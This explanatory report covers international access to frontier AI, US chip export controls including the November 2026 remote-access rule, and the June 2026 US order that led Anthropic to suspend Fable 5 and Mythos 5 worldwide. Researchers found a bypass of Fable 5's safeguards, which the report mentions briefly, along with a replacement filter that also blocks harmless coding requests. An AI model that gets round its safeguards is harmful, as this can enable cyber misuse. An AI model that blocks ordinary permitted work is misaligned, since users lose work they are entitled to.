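# International access to frontier AI and the terms on which it is granted

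## What access to frontier AI means and who can grant it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. American examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and the best Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi, are nearly as capable. International access to frontier AI means that people, companies and governments outside the countries that build these models can use them. For most of the world, this access depends on the consent of a foreign company and, increasingly, of that company's government.

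Developers train a model with a program that works through enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers become useful. The weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model, and everyone else has to ask someone who has both. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, which developers use by the thousand in large data centres.

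Governments can control chips more easily than model weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, so a seller can refuse to ship them. Trained models, like data and algorithms, are easy to copy, and one person's copy leaves no less for others. The usual legal instrument of control is the export licence, a government's permission to send, transfer or release a controlled item to a foreign person or place. A company can need a licence even to give a foreign employee access to a controlled item in its own office, because that can count as a release.

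### Where the developers and the chips are

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the countries that host frontier developers "producer states". In practice, these are the United States and China. All other countries are "dependent states", to varying degrees. The figures support this two-country picture, though they vary considerably depending on what is counted.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Curators label a model "notable" for a technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation, so the category is much broader than frontier models. Companies made 87 of the 95 models in the survey, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42.

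American and Chinese companies make almost all leading general-purpose AI models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, finds the same for the top-ranked models on a public leaderboard. In an older count, from when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. However, the last of the seven, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States.

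The most widely cited figure for compute is that the United States and China have 90 per cent of it. CNAS still used this figure in August 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski take it from CNAS. It comes from May 2025 data, in which the research group Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. A newer estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and dated October 2026, uses customs records and production data instead. By this estimate, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Because the methods differ, the lower combined share is weak evidence that compute has spread to other countries.

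Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so any single figure for China is highly uncertain.

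Neither producer state is self-sufficient. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The machines that print the chips' circuits also come from only a few suppliers.

### Five forms of access

People use "access" for arrangements that leave the user in very different positions. The table runs from the least control to the most.

| Form of access | What the user controls | Who can refuse it | Who can withdraw it later |
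|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access: use over a network while the provider keeps the weights | The requests, and what happens to the answers | The developer, any cloud company that resells the model, and their governments | The same parties, within days or less |
| Rented compute | The software that runs on somebody else's chips | The cloud company, its government, and the government where the data centre stands | The same parties, by closing the account |
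| Purchased chips | The machines | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and governments with a hold over either | Nobody, easily, after delivery; suppliers can still stop repairs, updates and replacements |
| Downloaded weights | The model itself, to run, alter and keep | The developer, by not publishing; a government that forbids publication or use | Nobody can recall a copy; developers can keep later versions closed |
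| Ability to train a frontier model | The whole process | Suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and their governments | The same suppliers, slowly, as each new generation needs new hardware |

Most people use frontier models through hosted access. They open a chatbot, or their software sends requests to the developer through an API, a connection that lets one program call on another. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 by API, making it the most common kind of release. Hosted access costs little to start and requires no expertise in running models. However, users have no copy of the model, so they can't keep using it if the provider ends the service.

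A user who rents compute chooses the model and leases the chips to run it. A country without a large data centre may therefore still have access to compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the machine locations on its map do not determine who uses the machines, because many are available remotely as cloud services. Even most frontier developers use chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Unlike an American developer, however, a ministry in Nairobi that rents from an American cloud company relies on a supplier under another country's government.

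A buyer who owns its chips doesn't have to rent computing power from a provider that could cut it off. Sellers and governments lose most of their leverage once the chips are sold, although Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that would allow remote enforcement of rules on chips already in use. They keep some leverage because a buyer who cannot get the next generation of chips gradually falls behind, even if its existing ones still work.

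With hosted access, the provider keeps the model and runs it, whereas a user who downloads the weights has the model but must find computers to run it on. Stanford HAI classifies open-weight models by whether their licences allow unrestricted use, use under some conditions, or only non-commercial use. A licence can make a use unlawful without preventing it. Woodward and Rogoyski value open-weight models as a hedge because no producer government can switch them off. They advise users to keep their own lawfully obtained copies, since a download site can disappear, and to maintain the capacity to run them. Running a model can take substantial hardware: Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), far more than an ordinary office server can hold. A user who runs it on rented chips has a permanent copy of the model but can lose access to the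 chips, so the order in the table is only a rough guide once people combine forms of access.

The ability to train a frontier model counts as access only in a loose sense, since no one grants it as a whole. A developer has to assemble chips, electricity, data and experienced staff, and any supplier can refuse. Cost is the larger obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. But better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best. Such a model is probably good enough for sorting hospital correspondence,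 but it may well not be for defending a network against an attacker who has this year's. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the two producers is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability.

### The terms of access

Two users with the same form of access can have very different terms. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, frames the issue as who may use these models, when, and on what terms. Six questions help describe a particular arrangement: who may use the model, which capabilities they get, what they pay, what they may use it for, how long access lasts, and who can end it.

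Suppose a hospital in Belgium uses an American model, through an American cloud company, to summarise patient records. The hospital is allowed to use the model because it has a contract with the cloud company, which has one with the developer. American export law can add a condition that appears in neither contract, such as a restriction on the user's nationality.

The hospital gets the capabilities of the version on general sale, with the developer's safeguards in place. Its security team may want a model that will search the hospital's own network for exploitable flaws, but the developer may offer that version only to vetted customers. RUSI describes such schemes at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer can also tighten the safeguards on the ordinary version, in which case the hospital formally keeps its access but can no longer use the model for a task that worked last week.

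The two American companies set the price. It could change for reasons unrelated to governments because, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, frontier developers have borrowed far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors staying confident. More parties decide what the hospital may use the AI for. The developer's usage policy rules out some uses, and European law on health data and medical devices prohibits others or sets conditions on them, so the hospital's own authorities can refuse uses that the US government and the developer would allow.

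A three-year cloud contract usually doesn't guarantee access to a particular model for all three years. Developers retire old models, and a replacement may need fresh testing before a doctor can rely on its summaries.

At least four parties can end the arrangement: the hospital, the cloud company, the developer and the United States government. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers of the big cloud platforms lost the models at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the developer, and that they usually had no contractual remedy. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend service. That promise offers some protection to a hospital whose records are on Microsoft's servers, but it would probably do little to keep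 another company's model running. If the order goes to the developer, the cloud company has no order of its own to contest, and a lawsuit would take longer than a hospital can wait for a discharge letter. Developers' commercial interests may be a better protection, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and do not want to cut off paying customers, but those interests did not prevent the June shutdown.

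If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own servers instead, no foreign company or government could shut it off remotely. The hospital would pay for machines and staff rather than for each request, and it would have to check the model's licence and maintain the safeguards itself. The model might also be weaker. Many hospitals would reasonably prefer the hosted service, provided they had planned for losing access to it.

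### Access, benefit, ownership and a say

The United Nations panel says that access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit, because useful deployment also takes data, skills, changes in how people work, and institutions, all of which are unequally distributed. A hospital with paper records, for example, gains little from a model that summarises electronic ones. Benefit sharing, the effort to extend AI's gains to other countries, therefore involves much more than giving people accounts. Rates of use are also not always highest in the countries that produce the most AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3 per cent in the United States. These figures count anyone who used AI, whether or not they had a frontier model or benefited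 from it.

People also confuse access with ownership, which governments are now spending heavily on. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, meaning government-backed efforts to build domestic compute, models or datasets. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud, for example, is an Oracle system with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. CNAS concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another without ending it. This seems right, but a little harsh on the spending, because a supplier can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, while chips in a government's own building keep working until they wear out.

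A country's citizens may use frontier AI every day without the country having a say in how it is governed. The United Nations panel judges that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them, and rely on systems they can neither build nor inspect. The European Union has more say than most. RUSI notes that under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can demand documentation from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. That gives the EU real power over products on the European market, but it does not oblige a developer, or the developer's government, to keep supplying them.

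## Export licences for AI chips and rented computing power

American export law covers most of the world's advanced AI chips, including many that never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, has authority over goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and some foreign goods made with American technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). That authority covers Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. A Malaysian company that buys them from a reseller in Singapore may therefore need a BIS licence.

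The effect of a licence requirement depends on how the US Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications. Most buyers get their chips after a delay if the bureau presumes approval, but almost none get them if it presumes denial. Under case-by-case review, a buyer can't know the outcome before applying.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips usually run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so TPP is much the same at either length. The TPPs of individual chips can also be added together, which lets BIS set limits for whole data centres.

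### From the 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applies to subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

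The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, could apparently still rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, while Chinese customers used others remotely.

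In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country's tier. Eighteen allies, including Belgium, Japan and Taiwan, could have bought chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries would have received none. Exports to all other countries would have been capped by national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) gives India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates as examples of this middle tier, and compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War.

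The quota was about 50,000 advanced chips per country, according to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*. A government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A company that met certain security requirements could get a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to 26.9 million in total processing performance per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A cloud company in Belgium could have bought any number of chips, while one in Poland would have had to get approved status or compete with other Polish buyers for the quota.

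The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule left developers free to publish the weights of open models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The quotas therefore never constrained anyone, though the older controls on China stayed in force.

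### The January 2026 policy on sales to China

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, at 15,832 TPP, and AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, fall within these limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. BIS attached conditions, including a 50 per cent cap on volume, checks on remote users and testing in the United States.

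By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee chair released. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the chips had shipped by that date. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The licences have therefore probably added little to China's compute so far.

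### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

On 15 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule binds companies before the public has had a chance to comment. This one took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

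Under the main test, the seller of the chips needs a licence if it knows that they are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 arms-embargoed countries. China is plainly the main target, but the list also includes Cambodia, Haiti, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose companies now face the same limit on renting American chips abroad as Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

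In export law, "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness of a high probability of one, and a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's own records of customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. In CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, the law professor Liu Han-Wei says that knowing one's customers becomes a condition of access to the hardware.

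Using an intermediary doesn't avoid the test. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble extends it to customers from other countries that train models for a company from a listed place, or provide models to one. If "provide" is read broadly, the chips a Singapore start-up rents to train a model would count towards the threshold if it sold a bank in Shenzhen the use of that model.

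BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. The law firms' summaries are less clear on whether to add up the capacity provided to different customers. WilmerHale describe a count of what all covered companies receive, while Katten advise operators to track each customer group, so a cautious operator would count all customers together.

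The test continues to apply after delivery. If a Japanese operator buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a new transfer that requires a licence. Operators that were already providing such services have 90 days from the effective date to obtain one, which works out to 17 February 2027. WilmerHale points out that this deadline covers operators providing "significant" computing power, a term the rule does not define, though BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

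BIS will review applications case by case. It made one exception to the licence requirement, for systems that only rank, filter or suggest things, such as online shop recommendations, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten noticed that the preamble contradicts this exception by requiring operators of such systems to have a licence after 90 days.

A separate licence requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end user is. BIS sees a heightened risk that chips sold in these countries may end up with prohibited users. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), BIS will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement when judging applications. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Only Holland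 & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Exports to most Middle Eastern countries already needed licences under the older controls.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own AI chips and have them made in foreign factories, by requiring a licence when the designer lacks approved or authorised status. This requirement disrupts some designers in Israel too. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its approval scheme for data centres and its control on model weights.

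The cases below are hypothetical, and they assume that no other restriction applies.

| Transaction | Licence under the chip rules? |
|---|---|
| A French cloud company buys 5,000 H100s for European customers | No, if the seller can obtain adequate records of customer checks |
| A Malaysian university buys 100 H100s for its own research | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company brings 10,000 H100s to Malaysia for local customers | No, but the supplier must report the shipment |
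| A Japanese data centre starts renting 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, because the parent is Chinese and the capacity is over the threshold |
| The same data centre rents that subsidiary 700 H100s | No under the new threshold; the older rule may apply if 700 is more than half its capacity |
| A data centre in Texas rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No, because the chips have not left the United States |

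The Texas case looks odd for a rule about remote access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued against controls on American cloud companies in its earlier *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, partly because few Chinese companies would seek their services while China's computing performance stayed relatively close to everyone else's. It no longer seems to be that close. Even so, analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* doubt that the big American cloud companies would risk serving Chinese competitors.

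### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to cross the 12,000,000 threshold. It takes 334 of the newer B200s, or five Nvidia racks of 72 B200-class chips each.

Suppose two data centres each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each provides 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, so each stays well under the limit if the sites run separately. If they are linked, the total is 12,665,600 TPP and the chip supplier or the operator needs a licence.

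How far would 760 H100s get a developer that wanted to train a large model? The Diffusion Rule would have begun to control weights at 10^26 operations, which makes a useful target. The following is a calculation, and it assumes that training achieves 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed:

- One H100 performs 15,832 ÷ 16 = 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.
- At peak, 760 of them perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second.
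- At 40 per cent utilisation, that falls to about 3.0 × 10^17.
- Dividing 10^26 by this rate gives about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years.

Training with 8-bit numbers would take about half as long. Newer chips would not change the training time much, because the threshold is based on performance and a developer would get fewer of them. To finish in 90 days at 16 bits, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

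The threshold is therefore far below what a training run of this size requires, and it also covers more ordinary work, such as adapting an existing model or running one for customers. A developer could in principle rent 700 chips from each of 40 unconnected suppliers, but these would be a poor substitute for one large cluster because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low and note that the Diffusion Rule allowed small orders more than twice as large. That comparison is a little inexact, because the older allowance limited each customer's yearly purchases, while the new threshold limits what a data centre provides to companies from the listed places.

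### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to treat rented computing power as outside the export rules. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, though rules against assisting certain weapons programmes still applied. A second opinion, in 2011, said that cloud companies did not need licences for foreign IT staff merely because those staff could access customers' controlled data. BIS (2014) then decided that people who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export of that software. By the same reasoning, a person in Nairobi who uses a model on a server in Virginia does not receive an export of the model.

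These opinions answered particular companies' questions, and Latham & Watkins caution that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. Still, many in Congress concluded that BIS lacked the power to control rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that power by extending export control law to foreigners' use of controlled items over a network, where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to write rules on which items and users need licences. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024 and the current one on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has not passed it, so it is not law.

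The November rule went ahead without it. BIS argues that it is controlling the chips, which export law clearly covers, according to how people will use them. That seems a reasonable basis for refusing a new shipment, but it is harder to defend when the chips have been in a foreign data centre for two years and only the tenant changes. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule, and notes that BIS does not identify the specific prohibition behind the 90-day licences.

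The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now makes the even bolder claim that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The claim will surprise many operators, and CNA's explainer states that such rentals had not been illegal. In May 2025, BIS described training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. That warning would be strangely mild if the largest of these arrangements already required a licence.

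Congress may settle part of the dispute. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips of the B200's generation to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law at the time of the report.

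### What the controls have done to China's compute

China has much less computing power than the United States, and chips seem to be the main reason. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips need more energy for the same work.

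We would expect this if the controls worked, but it does not show how much of the gap they caused. American cloud companies would probably have outspent their Chinese rivals anyway. The approvals under the January policy give a rough idea of how much computing power was at stake. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had the equivalent of around two million H100s. If most of the 880,000 approved chips were H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, delivering them all would have raised that total by about two-fifths. None had arrived by May, months after the policy changed, which suggests that American licensing is not the only constraint on China's computing power.

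Smuggling has supplied about a third of China's compute, not counting what was rented in Southeast Asia, which shows how poorly the controls have worked. Enforcement has recently become more serious. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other Southeast Asian firms on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Megaspeed is accused of helping supply restricted chips to China, and it says its business is lawful. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can report where its chips are.

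Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*, by Latiff and Kok, reports that shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7 per cent after the November rule came out, and quotes the analyst Neil Shah calling the loss of rented compute a "massive long-term catalyst for decoupling". The controls may well have sped up China's effort, but they did not start it. China's plan for a world-leading chip industry by 2030 dates from 2014, eight years before the first of these controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The one-day rise in SMIC's shares is also better evidence of expected sales than of the company's ability to make a chip that matches Nvidia's.

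Huawei's limited chip output suggests that the controls have, for now, delayed China in matching the United States in computing power. They have had less effect on capability, since the best Chinese models come close to the American ones. The chip shortage probably matters more for how many users a Chinese company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run.

### The cost to third countries

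Much of the cost of the November rule will fall on countries that are not its target. The five countries that now need licences have about 7 to 9 per cent of the world's working data centre capacity, according to DBS Group Research, quoted in The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'*. Malaysia has the most to lose. It has approved about $95 billion of data centre investments since 2021, and only about 30 per cent of its data centres' contracted power is linked to American companies. Shares in two Malaysian data centre suppliers fell almost 20 per cent the day after the announcement.

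The effect on the wider economy looks smaller. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027 in the worst case, The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports. That case assumes that data centre operations suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. An analyst at Macquarie expects "a slowdown, not a halt". Both forecasts date from the first weeks of the rule, before anyone could know how readily BIS would grant licences.

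The rule also affects the terms of access, which growth figures don't measure. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, counts telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects among the hardest hit, because they want their own chips. Customers who rent from an American cloud company will be affected much less, since their supplier is exempt from the new destination licences. A Thai university that gives up waiting for a licence can still rent the same chips in Bangkok from an American company. It will probably get them sooner, but the supplier will be able to switch them off.

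## When using or releasing an American model needs government permission

The chip controls do not stop people and businesses abroad from using American models over the internet. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for such use of two models from one company, but it has since withdrawn the requirement. Sanctions aside, no published American rule now requires a developer to get permission to release a model or serve it to foreigners. Developers still have good reason to consult the government before a major release, because the department could reimpose the requirement overnight.

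### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Most of the order concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on new models, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

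Classified tests measure a model's cyber capabilities. If a model scores above a certain threshold, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model while others can't.

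In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Some accounts, including DW's, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model.

### The letter of 12 June and the worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

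At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The department uses such letters to tell a single company that specified exports need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had previously used these letters to block chip sales to China. Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter and reported, in an article carried by Newstimes (2026), that it prohibited giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

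Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it switched off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic then updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic becomes able to tell foreign users from American ones, a future order might cut off only the foreign users, and the government would hear far fewer complaints from American customers.

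The department acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow finding that exposed a few minor flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

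Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it at least named the models it had tested, whereas Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when a member pressed him on who had done the analysis. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and consider them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why one bypass justified a worldwide ban, although CAISI may have formed that view only after the ban began.

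### Who regained which model, and when

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two further letters. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic describes the organisations that regained Mythos 5 as American. For the next four days, the only version available to any customer was Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This order makes sense because the government can vet a short list of security teams but not hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

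On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A new filter blocks the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work and sends them to an older model, which makes Fable 5 slightly less useful to customers than before.

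The return of Mythos 5 took longer. Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models, but its more detailed account, dated the day before, describes restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. The company was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, domestic and foreign. No licence was required by then, so those partners were waiting on an informal understanding between Anthropic and officials. The European Union was in a similar position. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

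| Customer or employee | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| American organisation on the approved list | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Other American customer | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Ordinary customer abroad | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Foreign security partner | Neither | Neither | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 still under discussion |

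Some secondary accounts describe this sequence imprecisely. HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, when Anthropic had released only an earlier Mythos model. S&P Global describes the outcome of the negotiations as a partial reversal, which fits the letter of 26 June but not the one of 30 June.

The US government lifted the controls on conditions. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic therefore has to cooperate with the government to keep its foreign customers, while its competitors can in theory decline to do so.

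### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

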